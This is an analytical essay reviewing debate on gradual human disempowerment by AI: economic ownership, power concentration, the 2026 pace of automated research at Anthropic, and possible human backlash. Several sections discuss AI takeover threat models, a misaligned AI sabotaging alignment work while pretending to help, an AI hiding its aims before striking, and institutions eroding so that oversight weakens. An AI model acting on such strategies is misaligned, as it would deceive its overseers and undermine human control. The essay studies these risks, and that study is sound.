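Tom Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from 2025, Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of the story end with either misaligned AI or power concentration, where a small group of humans holds most of the power. Davidson accepts that all humans could lose out even if developers had solved alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

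A person with no job and no political influence might not care much whether power had passed to AI or to a few people, but the remedies differ. Spreading share ownership more widely would help if the danger was a handful of very rich people, though much less if shareholders as a group were losing control to AI.

### Where the income would go

Davidson's economic argument is that people can lose their wages and still keep what they own. As long as AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, though probably to a small fraction of humanity. Competition need not change this, because an owner who lets AI run a company without any oversight doesn't slow it down and still collects the profits.

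Davidson then supposes that AI systems earn wages. Because companies can quickly build more computers and run more copies, competition between the copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $3, for example, companies can profit by adding copies until the wage falls close to $1, which leaves each AI almost nothing to save. If some AI systems earned more anyway, Davidson thinks governments could easily tax that income at over 50% and give the money to people.

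One commenter on the post replied that the argument about wages would also imply that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue towards their costs. But some companies earn more than they spend and use the surplus to gain a lasting advantage, and some AI systems might do the same. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably stay a little above the minimum.

The tax may also be hard to collect. AI systems could form legal organisations that blur the line between business spending and their own consumption. If the AI managing a company wanted more copies of itself, it could build a data centre for them and record the cost as an investment. Davidson found this an interesting way for the economy to shift towards what AI wants, and noted that it could happen even if nobody paid AI a wage.

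Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, treat taxing autonomous AGI systems as a harvesting problem. Heavy taxes now would leave AI with less to invest, and so less to tax later, just as a large catch leaves fewer fish to breed. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people discount the future. By this logic, a patient society might tax AI lightly for decades to collect more later, and AI would hold a growing share of the wealth in the meantime.

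### A request for one complete story

The first long comment on the forum post announcing the paper raised a similar objection. The commenter thought the dynamics Kulveit and colleagues describe could well lead to a frightening concentration of power, but couldn't see how everyone would lose. They asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why a politician wouldn't win an election by promising to stop if people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods. They wanted a simple story, even a caricature, in which each step is plausible and leads towards AI systems holding power and pursuing values no human endorses.

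The commenter expected people to keep control as long as three conditions held:

1. Developers who want to prevent AI from lying egregiously to them can do so.
2. No powerful society gives AI strong property rights before it is fairly confident that AI shares human values.
3. There is no world war so intense that people accept a serious risk of destroying humanity.

Under these conditions, owners would know what their AI was doing and could replace it. The commenter was not very confident that the first condition would hold, and put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme at perhaps 20%.

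In reply, a defender of the paper expected the second condition to fail first. Governments might refuse AI formal rights, but competition would push companies to let it make their decisions anyway. Shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and many chief executives don't understand most of it either. An executive who noticed the company doing harm could shut down a department, but could not stop rivals from doing the same harm.

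The commenter answered that shareholders get their money anyway, which is why people are happy to buy shares in companies they don't understand. This is a strong point, because the reply explains how owners could stop understanding what their companies do, but not how they would lose their income. The request for a complete story was still unmet.

### How AI could acquire assets

Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* partly explains why some new wealth would go to newcomers, which the comparison with the landed aristocracy depends on. To keep all the gains from growth, owners would have to charge each user of their capital exactly what it is worth to that user, and Millidge argues that they don't know enough to do this.

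Feudal landlords knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set the rent to take almost all of the tenant's surplus. They knew much less about what a factory would earn. If a landlord charged £100 for a site where a factory would earn £1,000 after its other costs, the industrialist would keep £900 and could use it to build a second factory. Millidge expects AI agents to gain in the same way if they understand new industries better than the humans who finance them.

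One reader objected in the forum discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that its argument assumes the agents work for themselves. If people could build aligned AI that was just as competitive, the right comparison would be an industrial revolution in which aristocrats owned, say, 90% of the capital and 90% of the industrialists worked to make aristocrats richer. The aristocrats would have had little trouble keeping their share. Another reader noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. A third replied that this counts only the families who kept their titles. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, around 2% of the population, and far fewer people live on land rents today.

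People could also choose to let AI acquire assets. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents many of the legal rights of adults, including the rights to own themselves and make contracts. Without such rights, an AI could still act through a person who lent it a bank account and a legal identity. Davidson would want a human to ultimately own any company run entirely by AI, unless there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

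### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that AI systems own or effectively control 1% of all assets and people control the other 99%. AI-controlled assets grow 15% a year, while human-owned assets grow 8% a year after people have paid for what they consume. After t years, the ratio of AI-controlled to human-owned assets is

(1/99) × (1.15/1.08)^t.

After about 73 years, the ratio reaches 1, meaning that AI controls half of everything. If AI-controlled assets grow 30% a year, this takes about 25 years.

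| Growth of AI-controlled assets | Years until AI controls half | Human-owned assets by then | Tax on AI's returns that would keep its share at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 73 | About 280 times the starting amount | 47% |
| 30% a year | 25 | About 7 times the starting amount | 73% |

People become much richer in both cases, so the disempowerment is relative. A 50% tax would prevent it at the slower rate but not at the faster one.

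Cutting AI's initial share of all assets a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, would only about double the time the slower case takes, from about 73 years to 147. But if AI started with nothing and never acquired anything, its share would stay at zero however fast the economy grew. The result therefore depends on whether AI-run entities ever own or effectively control assets.

It also depends on the gap between the growth rates. Davidson points out that people could have AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists do for their clients today, so human investors might earn the same returns as AI. Any remaining gap would come mostly from what people spend, as in Christiano's example of an AI that reinvests everything. In a 2026 interview with Trammell and another economist, Alex Imas, Patel suggested that some people or AI systems might value accumulating wealth for its own sake and so spend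 almost nothing.

### Who could buy the best investments

Good advice doesn't help people who can't buy the assets, and when Davidson's post appeared, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A participant replying on Kulveit's behalf suggested that AI systems inside successful companies could exploit their position by copying themselves. But another pointed out that rules on who may invest would probably restrict AI at least as much as people. The humans with access to both the investments and AI advice would gain the most, so limited access is better evidence that power would concentrate in a few people than that AI would own the assets.

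Several economists have recently reached similar conclusions. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit was wrong about the past but will probably be right after full automation. In an economy that needs workers, extra machines eventually become less useful because there are too few people to operate them. Robots that can do all the work stay useful even as their numbers grow, so their owners can keep reinvesting at high returns.

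Trammell and Patel also expect the investments with the best returns to be closed to ordinary savers. An American cannot buy a direct stake in xAI through a workplace pension, they write, "but the sultan of Oman can". Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. If shocks such as wars and revolutions also stopped breaking up old fortunes, they think a highly progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

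*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, published by Astral Codex Ten, sets out a related argument. If everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI, everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was when AI took over all work. Nobody could catch up by founding a company, because AI would do that too. That distribution might already be very unequal, since shares in AI companies could rise enormously in the final years before full automation.

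*Unequal Ownership* (Eldar and Van Loo, 2025) reports that wealthy households already own a disproportionate share of public companies, and that this is a growing problem. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) warns that people with few savings might be unable to support themselves if AI took their jobs. Taxes may not reach the owners of capital. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), some countries' capital gradually passes to foreign owners, whom a wealth tax based on residence cannot reach.

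Extreme inequality wouldn't necessarily mean poverty. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a scenario in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to foreigners. The billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before 1% of it came to the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. If it doubled every six months, that would take eight years. The recipients would be comfortable, but they would depend on the donors' generosity.

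These models mostly describe how wealth would be divided among people, and they cannot show that people would keep it. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, lists the unstated assumptions in Trammell and Patel's argument: humans remain the main holders of capital, they keep investing sensibly alongside far more capable minds, and everyone respects their property claims indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues dispute these assumptions. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, discusses more conventional issues, such as how easily machines can replace workers and who really pays a tax on capital.

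### Formal power and real power

Davidson finds it even harder to see how political leaders would lose power. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people run them. Like Greenblatt, he thinks aligned AI would warn these people if they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to negotiate with each other. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take charge of whatever the systems had gained.

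Kulveit doubts that people who hold power on paper would keep it in practice. His example is HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors were collecting customs for the king by the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the revenue. The authority still works in the king's name, but he no longer controls the money. In the same way, people might legally own the income from AI but have very little say in how it was used.

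The example is accurate but limited. According to the Institute for Government's *Future challenges for the monarchy* (2023), King Charles has very little autonomy as head of state. Parliament abolished the monarch's power to dissolve it and later restored that power.

But one reader of Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose their power through a slow and subtle process. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded. James II was driven from the throne, and his successor accepted much tighter limits. After the French also executed their king, British monarchs had good reason to give up their remaining power peacefully. This reader thought the equivalent for AI would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the others surrendering, which is much closer to a takeover.

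The history mostly supports the objection. According to The SAIS Observer's *Monarchs, Magnates, and Minions* (2025), the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution of 1688 had decisively ended the king's claim to rule without Parliament well before American independence. A later, peaceful phase involved less power. The Washington Examiner's *When Charles III meets King Donald* describes the monarch after 1782 as surrendering "what few powers he still had".

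Another problem with the analogy is that the kings lost their power to other people, who wanted it and could raise an army. If AI systems took Parliament's place and wanted the revenue for themselves, Davidson would call them misaligned. If they collected it for a different group of humans, the result would be power concentration. Their case shows that a king's title is poor protection, but it is not an example of everyone losing power at once.

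Kulveit also returns to the idea that government AI would serve the state itself, leaving officials to approve decisions they no longer shaped. The alternative is to align the AI with one person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee their loss of influence and change the AI's goals. And if an AI was aligned with the state, why wouldn't it pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people? Kulveit would have to answer that institutions often serve their own survival better than their stated purposes.

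### Davidson's case for the other side

Davidson's story about people adopting beliefs that justify handing decisions to AI is part of a fuller attempt to show how everyone could lose. In the first version, AI doesn't seek power but is only partly aligned. About 20 leading companies and several rival blocs develop it, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt it for customers. To compete, people have to use AI that diverts more than 99% of the value it creates to its own pursuits. A user who gets $1 of every $100 still does better than a neighbour who refuses to use the AI, but humanity's share of the total shrinks.

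Since nobody expects to die, leaders have only weak selfish reasons to stop gradual disempowerment. Agreements between countries are also hard to verify. One country's AI would need to inspect the training data and code of the other country's AI to be sure that it would keep a promise, but the other country would refuse because the inspector might pass on its secrets. Davidson, however, expects fewer people to hold power, which would make cooperation easier. He also doubts that AI would stay only partly aligned for long if millions of capable AI researchers were working on the problem.

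The second version assumes that developers have solved alignment. Companies could sell truthful AI, but customers prefer flattery, and truthful AI makes the companies look bad. Eventually the companies deceive themselves too, and even their owners have no honest adviser. A minority that still wants the truth can invest well and keep its share of wealth, but that share might be under 1%. If people voted on how to use the resources of space, the minority would lose.

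Davidson found this version more convincing than expected, but still didn't consider it a major threat. AI has to be truthful wherever users can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep truthful models for internal use, and their employees would have strong reasons to want them.

One of the paper's authors replied that leaders might give up power knowingly. A leader could accept an offer to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which the AI would do as it pleased. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same, because those who lost the short-term contest would have nothing left to protect. Davidson thought this still involved misalignment, since an aligned AI would keep representing the leader's interests. The author answered that people might deliberately build AI that seeks power even if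 they knew how to build a safer kind, especially if the safer AI performed much worse.

That reply keeps Davidson's two categories but changes what misalignment covers. If people choose misaligned AI because it outcompetes aligned AI, researchers could find a technical solution that nobody uses. Zvi goes further and expects people to voluntarily hand AI more and more power even if the AI is aligned with its users and developers. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive this for long.

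Power concentration might not be the end of the process either. Another participant in the discussion accepted that a few very rich people could keep humanity alive with a small part of their fortunes, but doubted that they would want to forever. The participant thought they might come to prefer successors of some kind to ordinary humans, who take up land and energy. Davidson replied, much as Greenblatt does, that supporting everyone would be extremely cheap, even if each person had up to eight children. So the cost is probably not the main obstacle, but people without wages or political power could not insist that anyone pay it.

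## Whether the scenario depends on how fast AI research is automated

Institutions usually change slowly, so gradual disempowerment would need time. Kulveit and colleagues argued that incremental progress in AI would be enough to cause it, but they said much less about what would happen if progress were fast. An intelligence explosion might lead to a takeover before institutions had time to erode. Automated research might also produce AI good enough to replace people everywhere. Even if developers kept AI aligned through the explosion, people could still lose their influence afterwards. People who had already lost influence might also find it harder to resist a takeover. These possibilities are compatible, and how quickly AI research sped up in 2026 affects how to assess each of them.

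### Research automation in late 2026

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.

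The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to them, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own. Claude was rating its own contribution, so the ratings may be biased.

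Claude also writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to company data released in June and reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic gave a similar figure for September in a securities filing. But writing more code does not speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at the company could get done. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, disagree with it.

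METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

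The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Once such a researcher exists, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

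| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Adjust the group's full model to match a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's measurements of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported estimates of how much AI increases researchers' output | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group has also changed its mind quickly. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as their story predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes to their forecasts. Under even their most aggressive model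 at the time, the speed-up they inferred three months later had less than a 4% chance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in January in *When AI Builds AI* that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

### Takeover could come first

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author wrote that the paper mostly describes the effects of sustained technological unemployment, without breakthroughs in alignment or cooperation. The co-author conceded that "things are likely to move faster" would be a good objection to this scenario, but still thought that keeping civilisation aligned with people might be a second alignment problem.

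*AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion that takes nine months, while wages take about three years to collapse in Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario. A misaligned system could therefore take over while most people still had jobs and governments still depended on their taxes.

Research could also become automated well before other work, so AI could speed up AI research considerably before most employers could do without people. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, two of them among the strongest available, on tasks from the research group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

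But "gradual" can mean years rather than decades. Zvi compares the word to "slow takeoff", which AI researchers use even for a transition of a few years. He also cites Benjamin Todd's suggestion that gradual disempowerment might take 5 to 10 years. Fast progress would shorten this further by giving companies better AI to replace people, though laws, factories and habits would still take time to change.

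Fast automation of AI research rules out gradual disempowerment only if something else, such as an AI takeover, happens first. People as pessimistic as MIRI will see little point in planning for a future without a takeover, but someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10% still has to plan for the other 90%. One participant in the discussion put the chance of direct takeover at roughly 10%, and the chance of something like gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power at about 40%.

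Recent evidence makes a fast intelligence explosion look more likely than it did when the paper came out, which strengthens the objection. But that evidence is much less informative about whether the explosion would end in takeover.

### Both may need the same kind of AI

Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI eventually does almost everything better or more cheaply than people. If human researchers can build such AI step by step, gradual disempowerment doesn't require automated AI research. But if they run into problems that only AI can solve quickly enough, replacing people everywhere may depend on an intelligence explosion.

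The November forecasts fit this second possibility, because they predict that automated AI researchers will arrive first and probably build systems that can do all white-collar work soon afterwards. In that case, anyone preparing for gradual disempowerment would also have to think about how the intelligence explosion would go.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson cites automated research as a reason the scenario may not be stable. He thinks the scenario is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but not trying to seize power. Takeover is the main danger if AI is badly misaligned, and he doesn't think people would lose control if it is very well aligned.

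Developers in this middle situation would put millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. In a year, a million of them would do the equivalent of 100 million years of human thinking. Davidson expects one of two results. If the systems are aligned well enough to make real progress, they produce better-aligned successors, which make further progress. If they are misaligned enough to sabotage the work while pretending to help, the danger is again a takeover.

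If each generation of AI has 80% of the misalignment of the one before, about 11% of the original misalignment remains after ten generations. If each has 120%, misalignment grows about sixfold. These numbers are invented, but they show why a middle level of misalignment might not last. It stays stable only if something keeps each generation about as misaligned as the one before.

Davidson considers one way this might happen, in which AI systems care only about getting a good score, and so neither try hard to solve alignment nor hide their failure to do so. He expects people to notice this but isn't sure they would fix it. Developers might also solve the technical problem and then choose not to build AI that tells the truth and serves people's interests.

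Commercial incentives could also keep AI only partly aligned, because a company might stop paying for alignment work once its customers were satisfied, however many AI researchers it had. And 100 million years of AI thinking might not achieve nearly as much as 100 million years of human research, because some experiments still take time and computing power.

Davidson's argument is therefore stronger evidence that researchers could fix mild misalignment than that companies would fix it. If automated research keeps speeding up, the technical problem may soon be solved, but Kulveit and colleagues' worry about whom the AI serves would remain.

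### What remains after alignment

Zvi divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. If they succeed, they face Phase 2, in which AI increasingly surpasses people at essentially everything. People then have to somehow keep effective control of the future, or accept losing it and try to make the result good for people anyway, which he considers very hard.

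On this account, gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on slow progress. A fast intelligence explosion that ended in aligned AI would bring Phase 2 sooner. Zvi expects competition to make Phase 2 harder than Phase 1 in one respect. If countries can't agree to pause AI development, which a few companies lead, he sees little hope that they could stop millions of businesses and individuals from using AI.

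Many people who expect an intelligence explosion think aligned AI would also solve gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours lists this idea among the main reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing. MacAskill and Moorhouse tested the idea more systematically by asking which problems people can safely leave to aligned superintelligence.

Waiting for AI to help with a problem sometimes makes sense. If AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, there is less to gain from searching for new drugs by hand today. But waiting fails if the problem arrives before AI can help with it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and it would then control the superintelligent AI that came later.

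Waiting also fails if a chance to act disappears. The norms governments are setting now for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and AI might not speed this up much. People who hold office at the start of an intelligence explosion may still hold it when the important decisions come.

Countries also lose the chance to make a deal while the winner is still uncertain. Suppose the United States and China each have some chance of reaching superintelligence first. Either might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, since the first part of one's wealth brings most of the benefit. They could agree in advance that the winner would share. Once one side had won, it would no longer have this reason to agree.

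One of the challenges MacAskill and Moorhouse list is that people may "deliberately or incrementally cede control to AI systems", and their test gives mixed results for it. Aligned AI could probably help governments design better taxes or voting systems after the explosion. But power would be harder to share out once a few people or institutions had it, and those few might also control access to the best AI advice.

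They also suggest agreeing on a trigger point, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers, so that people notice a series of small steps. If the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic kept growing by about four percentage points a month, it would pass 50% early in 2027. The trend could change, and leading half of all tasks under supervision differs from doing half of all the labour. Still, there may be little time left to agree on what should happen at that point.

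### How lost influence could help a takeover

Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote in the online discussion that the paper has too little on how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover. Douglas is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it might make takeover more likely, much as a race between AI developers does by encouraging companies to skip safety checks. The broader pressure to replace people might also remove the officials, engineers and soldiers who could otherwise resist a misaligned system.

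Douglas, who posts online as Raymond D, and Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a more general version of this idea in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (2025). They describe a feedback loop in which a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it. For instance, when organised crime spreads through a city, gangs intimidate witnesses and bribe the police, which makes further crimes easier to get away with and strengthens the gangs.

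The loop can damage people's ability to understand a problem, act on it or work together. If officials relied on AI to explain the economy, they might not notice that its explanations had become misleading. People could also notice a problem with an AI that ran the power grid but be unable to switch it off because no one had kept the skills to operate the grid by hand. Either weakness would help a misaligned system, even if nobody had intended it to.

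Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt argue that the point of no return usually comes long before the worst harm. For example, a cult member may become too isolated to leave years before losing everything. Zvi quotes a similar view from the researcher known as davidad, who thought in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control might be 1 to 5 years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. If this is right, safety planners should shift some attention from the final catastrophe to the period when people can still prevent it.

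Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit they don't have a tight argument that most existential risks work this way, and they make an exception for the most extreme intelligence explosions. A system that became vastly more capable within days would have little need for institutions to be weakened first. One reader argued that a misaligned AI would do better to pretend to be aligned and then strike suddenly, because people might react to a gradual loss of power.

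That gives a misaligned AI a reason to hide, but it doesn't stop people from weakening themselves in the meantime. A takeover that might have failed against a society run by people could succeed against one that had already handed its police, banks and power stations to AI. Fast research leaves less time for this handover, so the spiral matters most if at least a few years pass between useful AI and AI that could take over without such help.

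### Automated research as delegation

The handover of AI research to AI is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because each step makes sense to a company trying to keep up with its competitors. According to Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, avoiding deference to AIs becomes "increasingly uncompetitive" as they improve. Eventually, AI would do almost all the work of developing its successors, and would also manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. The essay recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety work, while making sure that they aren't scheming.

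Supervision is moving to AI as well. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, of which people review roughly the 50 most urgent. These reviewers depend on AI to pick out the records that need their attention, though this may be a sensible use of their time.

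METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. This is evidence of growing delegation rather than lost control, because people at Anthropic remained in charge.

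Researchers could also lose the influence that comes from being needed, which would be a small-scale example of the loss of implicit alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers form a kind of union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain red lines. They say this would have to happen soon, because most of the researchers' leverage will disappear once AI can do their jobs.

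If research is among the first work AI takes over, gradual disempowerment could begin inside AI companies before it reaches the rest of the economy. Planners would then have to consider it during an intelligence explosion as well as afterwards.

### Whether slow problems can wait

How much gradual disempowerment matters depends on both the speed of progress and whether developers solve alignment.

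| | Alignment solved | Alignment not solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | People avoid takeover by AI, but a few may gain most of the power, and institutions have little time to adapt | Takeover probably comes before institutions erode very far |
| **Slow progress** | People have time and good advice, but may still lose influence if AI mainly serves companies and states | Institutions come to depend on partly misaligned AI, which could also make a later takeover easier |

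Gradual disempowerment is most clearly a separate problem from takeover if alignment is solved, and most likely to be part of the takeover problem if progress is slow and alignment isn't solved. By late 2026, the evidence had shifted towards fast progress but had not settled whether alignment would be solved.

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can mostly wait to address gradual disempowerment until it starts to appear. By the time a takeover or an AI-assisted coup is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will fight back. A gradual loss of influence would give people time to notice what was going wrong and use powerful AI to help fix it. They would also have an enormous incentive to act if everyone was on the way to losing everything.

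This is a good reason to put takeover first when money and researchers are scarce. Work done today on, say, the details of a future tax might also turn out to be useless. But waiting works only if people can still respond later, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that ability.

Fast progress also weakens the case for waiting. If the process took five years, a government that spent two years recognising the problem and three passing a law would have no time left to see whether the law worked. Some decisions would be hard to reverse even if the process took much longer. A government can safely wait to set the rate of an AI tax until it knows what AI companies earn, but if it lets AI systems own property, it may struggle to revoke that right once much of the economy depends on it.

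## Whether people would notice, object and stop it

Davidson's case for waiting relies on people seeing their influence shrink and acting in time. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He expects people to react to AI strongly enough to change how it develops, possibly before the most capable systems exist, and therefore considers a smooth slide into disempowerment unlikely.

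### A slide without opposition

Jedlička accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. A weaker form holds that society also influences technology, but less than technology influences society. Jedlička grants that this thinking is sometimes useful, since a shortage of energy, for example, will limit AI whatever people want. But he thinks it leads forecasters to extend today's trends while assuming that people's attitudes won't change.

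He prefers a metaphor from Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also open the door, often because someone who wants to go through has hired them to.

In the 2025 paper, as in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, damage leads to more damage. Jedlička's most specific criticism is that neither describes damage provoking a reaction that reduces it. This overstates the case against the 2025 paper, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider voters and governments restraining AI companies, and argue that such restraint would weaken. But they say little about open conflict. Jedlička points out that they mention revolt only in passing and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it, so they never explain who would fight or whether the rebels might win.

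### How a reaction could start and spread

People respond to what they believe is happening, even if they are wrong. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička expects beliefs about AI to have similar effects. For instance, if the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, people will still be angry at AI.

Beliefs start to matter politically when people organise around them. Jedlička imagines two blocs. AI companies, their staff and others whose income depends on the industry would defend it, while people who had lost their jobs or independence would oppose it. He sees early signs of opposition in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier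 victims of automation did.

Early decisions can also be hard to reverse. The British Parliament settled a dispute over railway gauges in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. Jedlička expects similarly lasting effects from choices such as whether companies publish their models for anyone to run or only sell access to them.

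Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because countries may choose differently. The European Union has a stronger tradition of workers' rights and social security than the United States, so it might absorb job losses more easily, and the Chinese Communist Party can directly control how companies deploy AI.

He also expects AI to divide people through their personal relationships. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. People who grow up with AI carers may want to defend AI. Others may feel that AI limits their freedom and push back, a response psychologists call reactance.

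Some of these mechanisms would contribute to disempowerment. Early choices can make delegation harder to reverse, attachment can make people less willing to reverse it, and the industry's defenders might win. The list is good evidence that societies could develop in different ways, but weaker evidence that people would keep control. Jedlička concedes much of this, writing that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and that societies that have escaped earlier technological traps may not be as lucky with AI that is cleverer than they are.

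### Reacting before the event

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a separate break that happens when people expect the technological one and act on that expectation. Their reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so protests and delayed laws are not enough. People alarmed by a prediction of superintelligence could then prevent it, making the prediction false. They could also try and fail, and the technological singularity would still arrive.

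This fills a gap, because the 2025 paper mostly describes how people respond after they have lost influence. But Jedlička does not say what would make a reaction strong enough, and leaves that to future research. He also allows that events could follow the paper's account for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. His view is therefore hard to test, because years without unrest would not count against it.

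### Whether resistance would still work

The best answer Kulveit and colleagues have to the objection that people would stop gradual disempowerment combines two of their earlier arguments: a company or country that holds back on AI loses ground to its rivals, and replacing workers and soldiers with AI removes the leverage people would need to resist.

A rough calculation shows how workers could lose leverage. Suppose the pressure they can exert equals the share who have lost their jobs to AI, and so have a grievance, multiplied by the share whom employers still need, and who can therefore strike. When AI has displaced 10% of workers, the pressure is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It peaks at 0.25 when AI has displaced half of them. At 90% it is back to 0.09, although nine times as many people have lost their jobs as at 10%. The formula is invented, and it leaves out voting, since people keep their votes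 when they lose their jobs. But it shows why the timing of a reaction matters, since people who acted on what they expected to lose could do so while most of them still had leverage.

Jedlička cites the Luddites, who were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Both groups show that people do organise against machines that threaten their living. But the government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. British workers later won unions, higher wages and the vote, but mines and factories still needed their labour. Workers whom AI had fully replaced would not have that leverage.

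Europeans had more success against genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s, shoppers objected to them, supermarkets dropped them from their own-brand products, and the European Union stopped approving new ones until 2004. Public opposition has kept most of these crops out of Europe's fields, even though they were profitable and farmers in the United States, a major competitor, use them for nearly all their maize and soya.

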